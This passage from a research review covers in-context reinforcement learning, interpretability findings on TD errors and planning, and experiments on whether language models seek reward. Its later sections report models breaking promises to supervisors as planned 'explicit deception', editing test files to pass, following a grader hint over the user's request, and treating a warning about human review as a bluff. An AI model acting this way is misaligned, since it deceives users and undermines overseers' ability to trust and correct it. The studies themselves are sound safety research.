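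The fourth task comes from Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys. The network saw two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always earned a reward, and chose between them over six trials while their positions varied at random. A successful network guessed on the first trial and was nearly always right from the second, even with pictures it had never seen in training. Only 14 of the 50 networks reached this level, and the published learning curves average those 14. The networks also had to steer their gaze around a simulated screen, so the failures may have had little to do with learning from reward.

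In another simulation, the team tested directly whether a reward signal drove the inner learner. They fed the network the TD error in place of the reward and let it choose between a safe lever that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky one that sometimes gave 4. With the weights fixed throughout, the network chose the risky lever less often when the team subtracted 4 from the signal each time that lever gave a reward, and more often when they added 1 each time it didn't. This is good evidence for the algorithm reading, since changing the signal changed the network's later choices.

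### Copying the record of a learner

All these networks except the copy of the Gittins player learned from reward, so they are only indirect evidence about systems that nobody trained to maximise it. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer purely to predict. They used the algorithm distillation described earlier, with records of ordinary RL algorithms learning thousands of separate tasks as the training data.

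One of the environments, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal square. The agent knows only its own position and gets a reward of 1 when it is on the goal. After training, the team froze the transformer's weights, let it choose the actions itself, and gave it new goals. Its total reward per episode rose to nearly the maximum. In a harder version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The transformer had encountered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions in training, but it still did nearly as well as possible.

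The transformer also learned from fewer attempts than the algorithms it had copied. This is partly because those algorithms had spread their experience over many parallel copies of the agent, and each record covered just one copy. But the advantage remained when the team used a single agent and kept only every tenth episode of its record. In the shortened records the learner improves in larger steps, so a network that predicts them well will also improve in larger steps.

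Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer in the same way on records of experts only, and it failed to explore or learn in most of the environments. When both transformers started with a record of mediocre play, the one trained on experts improved slightly and then levelled off, while the one trained on learners kept improving until it was nearly optimal. Learning also depended on how much of the record the transformer could take in. It began to appear when the input was about one episode long and became nearly optimal at two to four episodes. With less than that, the transformer can't compare one attempt with the next.

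It is hard to attribute a goal to this network, because it produces the action that a learner would probably take next. If the original algorithms had been learning to avoid the goal square, the same training would presumably have produced a network that kept getting better at avoiding reward.

### Predicting the best action

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used training data that did not come from a learner. Their *decision-pretrained transformer* receives a record, possibly collected at random, of actions and rewards from a task, and learns to predict the best action in that task. The researchers can supply the answer during training because they created the tasks. On slot machines with five levers, the trained network chose each lever at random according to its predicted probabilities, and the researchers added each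 result to its record. It performed as well as Thompson sampling and another standard method, although nobody had trained it to explore.

The two levers from earlier show where the exploration comes from. The left lever has won three times in four pulls, and the right one is untried. If every payout chance was equally likely beforehand, the right lever is better with probability 1/3, so a perfect predictor of the best lever assigns 2/3 to left and 1/3 to right. A player who always takes the likelier answer never tries the right lever, but one who draws from these probabilities tries it a third of the time. The probability that the right lever is better then rises to 11/21 if it wins and falls to 1/7 if it loses.

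Drawing actions like this is called *posterior sampling*, and Thompson sampling is the version for slot machines. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) divides it into three steps: form beliefs about which task this is, draw one task from those beliefs, and take the best action for that task. Lee and colleagues proved that their network is equivalent to posterior sampling if it has learned the training distribution perfectly and the recorded actions don't depend on hidden knowledge of the task. Under these conditions, the method used to collect the records makes no difference.

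Their other experiments fit this account. In a version of Dark Room, the network received records of random play with an average total reward of 1.1, and then earned 61.5. A network trained by algorithm distillation did worse with random records because it had learned to improve on the policy that produced them rather than find the best one. The team also tested slot machines where the result from one lever gives information about the others. They collected the training records with a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this information, but the network learned to use it and clearly outperformed that method.

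### Whether the networks really sample from a posterior

Real networks never learn their training distribution perfectly. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests for two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

A posterior sampler must respond only to the relevant totals. On a slot machine with fixed odds, for example, "win, win, win, loss" and "loss, win, win, win" are the same evidence, so it must respond to them in the same way. To test the network for this, the team reordered records by size of reward. Where rewards could take any value, they also replaced individual rewards with others that left each lever's total unchanged. They did this for 5,000 machines at a time and compared the network's probabilities before and after.

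The other property is that a player can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. In the example, the right lever has an even chance of winning on its first pull, and the average of 11/21 and 1/7 is 1/3, the probability the player started with. Testing this required networks that could generate imaginary continuations of a record, so the team built two variants that predict rewards as well as actions.

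Of the three kinds of network, the original design failed every test of the totals, and the variants failed nearly all of theirs. Chen and colleagues then rebuilt two of the networks so that the order of the record could not affect them. Both still failed the tests with replaced rewards, and the one that could generate continuations still failed the test of expected beliefs, so sensitivity to order wasn't the main cause of the failures.

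The results are stronger for some networks than for others. One variant predicts the best lever together with *that* lever's reward. Given that the right-hand lever is the best one, its chance of winning is 11/14 rather than 1/2, so imaginary results drawn from these predictions would be too favourable. Even a perfect predictor would then seem to fail the test of expected beliefs. The other variant avoids this problem because it predicts the next action and reward in records of good players. It failed all but two of its tests, yet on one type of slot machine it earned almost as much as Thompson sampling. With thousands of samples, a test can detect deviations too small to affect play, so the extremely low p-values don't show that the networks are far from posterior sampling.

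The two systems in the study perform about equally well but run different algorithms. The same can happen with networks trained by reward. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, suggest that the activations of such networks work as beliefs about which task they face. Kuo (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, found that networks with an added prediction objective represented these beliefs more accurately than networks trained by reward alone, even when both kinds made optimal choices.

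### The training objective and the training data

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts networks that distil existing RL algorithms with networks that discover their own. A system trained only to predict may need to copy an existing learner to acquire an inner one. The comparison between learners' records and experts' records seems to support this, because only the data differed.

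Decision-pretrained transformers are a counterexample, since they can become learners after training on random records. But their training data also include the right answer for each task, which somebody worked out from the rewards. Experts' records contain good actions too, but they let a network use the shortcut described earlier and predict each move from the previous ones. An inner learner seems to develop when the correct output depends on a hidden fact about the task, the rewards reveal that fact, and nothing easier does. Reward training on varied tasks meets this condition, as do learners' records and random records labelled with the best action.

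The data still affect how good the inner learner is. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) reports that networks trained to predict behaviour depend strongly on the quality of the recorded actions. When the data were random or poor, training the network to estimate the values of actions instead gave better results.

### Language models on slot machines

Language models learn mostly from text, which includes many accounts of people learning by trial and error, but their results on slot machine problems have been mixed. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that language models are in-context reinforcement learners, but notes that in earlier slot machine tests they often needed artificial help and still did worse than standard algorithms. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes tests from 2025 in which models explored too little. They were greedy, favoured actions that appeared often in the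 record, and failed to act on what they knew. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that a model's existing associations with words bias its exploration, a bias that a learner using only payouts wouldn't have.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) studied gathering evidence separately from using it. In its game, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in a given round, and then names the biased one. An ideal player succeeds in 67.8% of games. People and the best language models both succeeded in about 61%.

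Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their losses from choosing buttons poorly by only 3.0. Every model chose buttons worse than people did. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. These results cover models up to GPT-5, and later models may explore better.

Red lights carry no reward in this game. Each red light multiplies by 1.8 the odds that its button is the biased one, and each green light divides those odds by 5. The ideal player therefore goes back to a button that has just shown red and usually leaves one that has shown green. This would look like reinforcement learning to an observer who took red for a reward, although the player is only working out which button is biased.

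### Active inference agents

No published experiment appears to have tested for an inner reinforcement learner in an active inference agent with fixed weights. *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020) compared trained active inference agents with a reward-maximising one and found that the active inference agents collected similar rewards but explored more. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) describes an agent that adapts quickly to new situations, but the agent does so by updating its model of the world, as its designers intended.

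The standard design would also need to change, because an agent whose model includes the levers' odds can improve without an inner learner. An experimenter would have to leave the odds out of the model and let a trained network supply the policy. If the agent still improved on new machines, the experimenter would next alter the payout signal that reaches the network, as Wang and colleagues did, and see whether the network's choices follow the altered signal.

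## What has been found inside trained networks

To find out which algorithm a network with fixed weights is running, researchers examine its activations while it works, and then change them.

### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a network's activations, such as whether the network is about to give a right answer. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. The slot machine network described earlier stores one number for each lever. If it also kept an unused copy of the left lever's number, a probe could read the value from the copy as easily as from the original. But changing the copy, unlike changing the original, could never affect which lever the network pulls.

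A *sparse autoencoder* lets a researcher study a network without deciding in advance what to look for. Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, and a single number may help to represent many things. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to express the list as a combination of *features*, few of which are active at once, and to rebuild the list from them. The researcher then checks whether any feature rises and falls with a quantity of interest. A match shows only a correlation, and the method can miss things. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports a test in which a language model had inferred from its input how a set of words was connected, but sparse autoencoders recovered only part of that structure.

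Only an *intervention*, in which the researcher changes the activations and observes the result, tests for a cause. The simplest intervention sets some activations to zero, which can make a part of the network look less important than it is. In most of the cases that *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) examines, zeroing about 400 neurons, roughly half of a layer, had no effect on the output. In a test on grammatical gender in Spanish, zeroing 50 selected neurons produced errors 1% of the time, while shifting 50 to other values did so 49% of the time. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which later parts compensate when researchers remove an earlier one.

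Zeroing a part can also make it look more specialised than it is, because a damaged network may fail for reasons unrelated to what that part represented. An intervention is more informative if it replaces what the part represents with something else and produces the specific change in behaviour the researcher predicted.

### TD errors in a model trained on text

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) presented the first evidence of TD errors inside a large language model. They gave Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), three tasks in text form.

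In the first task, the model picks left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then picks left or right again to earn points. The first move never earns points, so a learner that considers only immediate reward has no reason to prefer either side. The team ran the game 100 times for 30 rounds each, with random moves in the first seven rounds. Llama often found the best pair of moves, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters stayed at chance. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices modestly better than a variant that ignored future reward, giving the choices in a run about four times the probability on average.

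The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 blocks and compared the features with the TD errors of the Q-learning model. The closest match, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so the TD error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. When the team changed the rewards or the results of moves partway through a game, the feature jumped as a TD error would. This method somewhat overstates the match, because the team picked the best of many features. They also averaged the TD error over the last four steps, partly because this fitted the model's activations well.

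Zeroing this feature before each choice made Llama earn fewer points and behave less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the feature in the same block that was least correlated with TD error didn't make Llama's choices any less like Q-learning. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 weakened the correlations that later features had with values and TD errors. The TD feature therefore affects how Llama plays the game, though the comparison is weak because the least correlated feature might do very little. A more specific test would be to raise the TD feature after the model picks left and check whether it then picks left more often. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues got this kind of result when they altered the reward signal that reached their slot machine network.

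In the second task, Llama read the record of a Q-learning program finding its way across a 5 × 5 grid and predicted the program's next move. When the team replaced the rewards in the record with random ones and left the moves alone, the predictions got worse, so Llama was using the rewards. But it might still have been copying moves from the most successful earlier attempt. In the version published in 2025, Demircan and colleagues tested this with a 7 × 7 grid and a random starting square in each episode. Copying was then about as bad as chance at predicting the program's moves, but Llama still predicted them well.

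On the smaller grid, some features correlated at 0.75 or higher with the program's TD errors, and zeroing four of them made Llama's predictions clearly worse. This fits the earlier argument that the obvious way to predict a learner is to apply its update rule. But these TD errors belong to the program Llama is predicting, and they don't necessarily guide Llama's own choices.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a list of words produced by a random walk through a hidden network of 15 words, each linked to four others, and predicted the next word. The best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%. A TD learner can learn such a network by estimating, for each word, how often the walk will later visit every other word, with later visits discounted. This table of estimates is the *successor representation*. Its TD error has the usual form, except that a visit to a word replaces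 the reward.

Llama's features correlated much more strongly with these TD errors (up to 0.60) than with the surprise of a model that only counts which word follows which (up to 0.18). When the team zeroed the best-matching feature, accuracy fell to 18.9%. Later blocks quickly recovered the TD signal, perhaps through the kind of self-repair that *The Hydra Effect* describes, but their match with the successor representation stayed weaker.

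The third task limits what the other two can show. If Llama computes TD errors for words that bring it no reward, finding a TD error in a model is not enough to identify a reinforcement learner. Sutton originally used TD learning for prediction, and a model trained to predict text may have acquired it for the same purpose.

The 2025 version also repeats most of the analyses on two other models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither played the two-step game as well as Llama, yet both had features with similar correlations to TD errors. A model can apparently contain the signal without learning much from it. The paper reports behaviour and correlations for these two models, but no interventions. It is also unclear how Llama produces the signal. Wang and colleagues describe weights that let attention layers carry out TD updates, but Demircan and colleagues didn't trace any such circuit in Llama.

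### Neurons that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value and TD error in models that were answering questions, mainly in mathematics. They defined the reward as 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model's final answer will be right.

To find *value neurons*, they trained a probe to predict this probability from the activations of one layer, then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of its inputs left, and the team called these value neurons. They named *dopamine neurons* by analogy with brain cells that signal errors in reward prediction. To find them, they divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from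 the end of each one. If the completions succeed 40% of the time before a certain paragraph and 90% of the time after it, the TD error for that paragraph is about 0.5. The team trained a second probe to predict these errors and pruned it in the same way. In the examples they show, one neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

Before the model has written anything, the value neurons predict its success only moderately well. Given one question that the model will get right and one that it will get wrong, they rank the pair correctly 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Ranking by question length alone achieves 62%, and for one of the models it beat the value neurons on both sets. The neurons may therefore partly represent how hard a question looks. At the end of an answer, the neurons' accuracy is mostly above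 80%.

The most striking result came from zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in layer 2 of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo.

| Test | Type of question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

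When the team zeroed the same number of neurons at random, accuracy on MATH500 was 77.0%. Zeroing neurons that a similar probe had selected for predicting the next token did not lower accuracy either. Zeroing value neurons in layer 5 did even more damage, leaving accuracy at 1.2%.

These neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but it's less clear that they matter because they represent reward. Xu and colleagues treat the spared factual recall as a sign that the neurons are specifically related to reward. But a right answer would earn the same reward on a factual question as on a mathematical one, so the comparison distinguishes reasoning from recall without testing whether the neurons represent reward. Other neurons show a similar pattern with no reward involved. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified small groups of neurons by the type of task they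 served. Disabling those for physical reasoning led models to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences, while disabling those for language introduced grammatical errors and largely spared reasoning.

Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary rather than conclusive evidence of a causal role. They note that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons might overlap with those with unusually large activations. Zeroing the neurons that earlier work had identified as having these "massive activations" did no harm, which somewhat weakens the second concern. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but don't report its results.

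The model in the table and the 14-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model that the team also used had both already undergone RL, in which their developers rewarded them for verifiably correct answers. To see whether RL had created the value neurons, Xu and colleagues applied their method to Qwen-2.5-7B, the base model for the one in the table. About 44% of the top 1% of neurons were the same before and after RL, compared with about 1% expected by chance. RL therefore didn't create the whole set, but the team reported no zeroing experiments on the base model.

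### Why predicting success is not learning from reward

The models in Xu and colleagues' experiments resemble the commuter in the earlier example, who computed TD errors without learning which road to take. The grader marks an answer only after the model has finished it, and the weights don't change, so reward can't alter what the model does next. A dopamine neuron that dips after a mistake tracks a fall in the chance of success. The model might use the dip to go back and correct the mistake, but it would then be using value without learning from reward.

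Xu and colleagues found a use for the signal outside the model. At each paragraph break, a program generated four possible continuations and kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. Because the program did the selecting, the result shows that the signal is useful but not that the model itself uses it. An experimenter could look for an inner reinforcement learner by showing the model the marks for its earlier answers, checking whether these neurons respond to them, and then altering the neurons' response to see whether later answers change.

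### A planner in a Sokoban network

The best-understood inner process is a planner. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Two teams each studied a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban by model-free RL. The two networks have the same design and run through their three layers three times before each move.

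Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto each square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Across the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive steps of computation, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaced some blocked routes with longer ones that worked. The plans became more accurate when the team made the player wait five steps before moving.

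The team then rewrote the plans. They built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes. They added the pattern of activations that the probe associates with "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long route. The player solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when the team added random patterns of similar size. Redirecting a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random patterns. This is much stronger evidence than zeroing could provide, because the team chose a new plan and the network carried it out.

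Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. Their network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square, and 59 of them store parts of paths. A "right" channel, for example, is active at squares from which a box will move right. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Changing the channels for the player's movement produced the intended move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% when using a probe's pattern for that movement. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probe gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan, like the spare copy in the slot machine network.

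The weights also show how the network builds a path. One group of weights extends a path square by square. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a learned optimiser, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. The activations along a path resemble the values of actions, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network uses them to choose between directions. But they aren't estimates of discounted reward, or even of total reward. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1, so a 20-step path should be worth 1 less than a 10-step path to the same result, but the activations don't fall with length like this. The network usually takes the shorter path anyway, because paths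 grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects to the target first. The team used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

This network only partly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Its bias towards short paths depends on how fast paths grow, not on any stored score. Even so, the network provides direct evidence of internal search, which Rohin Shah thought the slot machine experiments lacked.

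The network provides less support for Leventov. It was trained with reward, so it shows that inner optimisers exist but not that they arise without reward. It also isn't an inner reinforcement learner, because its input is the board, with no separate reward signal, and within a level it plans its moves instead of learning from rewards.

### Which readings the findings support

| Finding | Algorithm reading | Value reading | Goal reading |
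|---|---|---|---|
| Llama in the two-step game | Some support, since zeroing the TD feature made play worse | Supported | Untested; the prompt asked for points |
| Llama predicting a Q-learner | Llama tracks another system's learning | Supported, for the other system's values | Untested |
| Llama and the network of words | TD learning without reward or action | TD error, but for visits and not reward | Does not apply |
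| Value and dopamine neurons | Untested, since no reward reaches the model | Supported by probes; causal role uncertain | Untested |
| Sokoban networks | Not supported; they plan | Partly supported; path activations ignore the cost of steps | Aim at targets; no sign of beliefs about reward |

Llama's play in the two-step game comes closest to the first half of Leventov's conjecture. Training on text produced a system whose choices improve with reward and depend on something like a TD error. But Llama isn't an active inference agent, and its prompt described it as "an optimal reinforcement learning agent", so it may have been imitating such agents from its training text. Its efforts to earn points also can't show whether the goal reading is correct, because a model that was only following the prompt's instructions would make the same efforts.

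## Tests of whether language models pursue reward

To test whether a model pursues reward, researchers have to put reward in conflict with what the model's users or developers want. Language models are useful for this because developers first train them to predict text and only later train them by RL, so researchers can save copies of a model along the way, called *checkpoints*, and compare how they behave.

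### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner argued against the common assumption that RL produces agents that want reward. In the algorithms he considered, mainly policy gradient methods, a reward changes the network so that the computations that led to it become more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the button strengthens computations about those things. Even if the robot later learns what the button does and could seize it, no past reward has strengthened any tendency to do that. If the robot has come to care about clearing up rubbish, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

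Proofs that some RL algorithms find the policy that earns the most reward don't refute Turner, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A robot that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. Another objection is that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that aim at it. Turner replied that evolution didn't produce animals that aim at reproductive success, and that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, like the colour of the doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes.

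Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, which was that an agent has not yet learned about reward early in training, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. That may be true of a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before RL begins. If it happens to reason about what the grader will check and then scores well, RL can strengthen that kind of reasoning.

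He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce what he calls a reward optimiser, which reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, and which tries to influence the reward signal itself. Passing a test in an unintended way doesn't count. In support he cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude hardly ever modified its own reward function, even after training meant to lead it there gradually. (He takes a similar view of people, who on his account mostly learn to value things like dogs and not reward itself.)

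### Motives that training favours equally

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris address this question with their *behavioural selection model*. They define a motive as any computation that predicts which actions will lead to a certain result and favours those actions. A motive gains influence over a system when the actions it favours earn reward. To predict how much influence a motive will gain, one works out how a competent system with that motive would act in training and how much reward it would earn.

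Wanting reward does as well as possible by this standard, but so do several other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups them into three families. *Fitness-seekers* want to influence how the deployed system behaves, or want something that leads almost directly to that influence, such as reward. *Schemers* want something that deployment would make possible, such as long-term power, and cooperate with training to get it. *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that together earn just as much reward. Turner's robot would be a kludge if training left it with many separate habits and concerns about rubbish.

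Suppose developers train a coding model with a reward of 1 for each program that passes its tests. In 2% of the tasks, the tests are faulty and accept only a wrong answer. A model whose goal is to write working code averages a reward of 0.98 per task, while a model with any of the other motives in the table averages 1. After training, the developers offer the model control over its own reward in an isolated copy of the training system and observe what it does.

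| What the model wants | Sound test | Faulty test | Control over its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | Working code | Working code, which fails | No reason to take it |
| Reward | Working code | Wrong answer, which passes | Takes it |
| Deployment | Working code | Wrong answer, which passes | Refuses if taking it might prevent deployment |
| Long-term power | Working code | Wrong answer, which passes | Refuses for the same reason |
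| Passing tests | Working code | Wrong answer, which passes | No reason to take it |

RL slightly favours the last four motives over the first, but it doesn't select among those four because they produce the same programs. A model that wants reward and a model that wants to be deployed behave differently only when the developers make their offer. Redwood Research calls such offers "honest tests" and warns that a model may not believe them. If developers train against the models that accept, they may get models that want to be deployed, or reward-seekers that no longer trust the offer.

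Which motive a system acquires then depends on factors other than reward. Training can reinforce a general motive in every kind of task but a narrow one only where it applies, so varied training favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, variety similarly helps produce learned optimisers. A schemer must also reason that reward serves its long-term goal. If that reasoning makes no difference during training, it may fade and leave a system that simply wants reward. Kludges are faster, since acting on a habit takes less computation than working out what a grader wants.

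Real language models also fall short of the maximum reward, partly because RL can't reinforce a trick that a model never tries. Mallen has since added that the behavioural selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, which could matter more than anything the model includes. Under the behavioural selection model, reward-seeking is therefore a serious possibility but not the expected result, and Turner could accept most of this account.

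### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same way as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be the program that computes reward in training, an evaluator, or a monitor that watches a deployed model. This is a broader category than Turner's reward optimiser, which has to care about the reward signal itself.

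The obvious way to change a model's beliefs is to put new information in its prompt, but a capable model may recognise that this is a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users over the grader because it thought the graders would reward this. A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to its beliefs either, since it can act on a belief without mentioning it.

The team therefore used ordinary next-token prediction to train models on thousands of invented news articles, textbooks and company memos, set in a world where the desired belief is true. The documents never showed an AI acting on the grader's preferences, because the model might then have copied that behaviour without caring about the grader.

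Teaching a model one new belief about what the grader likes wasn't enough to show whether it pursues reward. If a model learns that the grader likes *list comprehensions* (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and starts to write them, it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, the team gave documents about an invented European law that favoured comprehensions to a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model concluded that the leadership must want comprehensions as well.

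The solution was to train two copies of each model on documents about two parties who disagree. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. If R is how often a copy writes comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

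If the copies write comprehensions 90% and 20% of the time, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users and zero for one that ignored both the users and the grader.

The team averaged the log-odds of R, ln(R/(1 − R)), across tasks instead of R itself, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 93.1%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5.

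To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

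The documents about the grader may also have been more convincing than the others. That would distort the size of a gap but wouldn't explain why the gap changes between two checkpoints trained on the same documents. Changes in the gap are therefore better evidence than its absolute size.

### The o3 checkpoints

The team applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from an RL run meant only to make the model more capable, with no safety training. They began with coding style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Each disagreement could involve the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law.

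Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. If later checkpoints had merely learned the documents better, those gaps would probably have grown too. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some others, perhaps because the models recalled the documents less often on those tasks.

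Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model can finish a coding task only by using a certain file-editing tool, and it can get permission to use the tool only by promising a supervisor that it never will. One copy of the model was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy was trained on documents with these two preferences swapped.

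The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds.

The 87% figure was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents. Nearly all of the gap came from the other copy, which became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty, even though its documents described the leadership as preferring finished tasks. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than before. The team suspects that reading so much about honesty had this effect regardless of which party was said to want honesty.

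A second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint. In one transcript from the promise test, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, predicted that the grader would run unit tests, called its plan "explicit deception", and carried it out. The team chose this transcript as a clear example, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

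Most of the figures come from a single round of training on the documents. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the results differed by at most 6 points. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably larger, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 78 points. All four checkpoints come from one training run, so how far the trend generalises is less certain.

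There is also some evidence from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its model Claude Fable 5 represents its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation concerns what a grader rewards, whereas the value neurons found in other language models predict whether an answer will be right. But the changes in behaviour were mostly in style and presentation, so they don't show that the representation controls more serious choices, such as whether to lie.

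### Models trained to cheat

*Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. A model can do this without seeking reward. For example, it could learn a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests without having any beliefs about who checks them. Conversely, a reward-seeker could behave well if it thought the grader rewarded good behaviour.

To test whether the two occur together in practice, the team used two models that Redwood Research had trained by RL on coding tasks, a version of gpt-oss-120b and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to pass the tests by editing the files that contained them.

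When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the gap in the grader's favour averaged 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that. The ranking also matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The Kimi figures are harder to interpret because the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

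### What safety training changes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of the late checkpoint's behaviour. When a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones, the model answers 4.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variations on this test. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or OpenAI's released o3. During training, the model became more likely to follow the hint when the label was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", which suggests that it was responding to more than an odd detail in the prompt. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt called this misaligned. When the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning,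 it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

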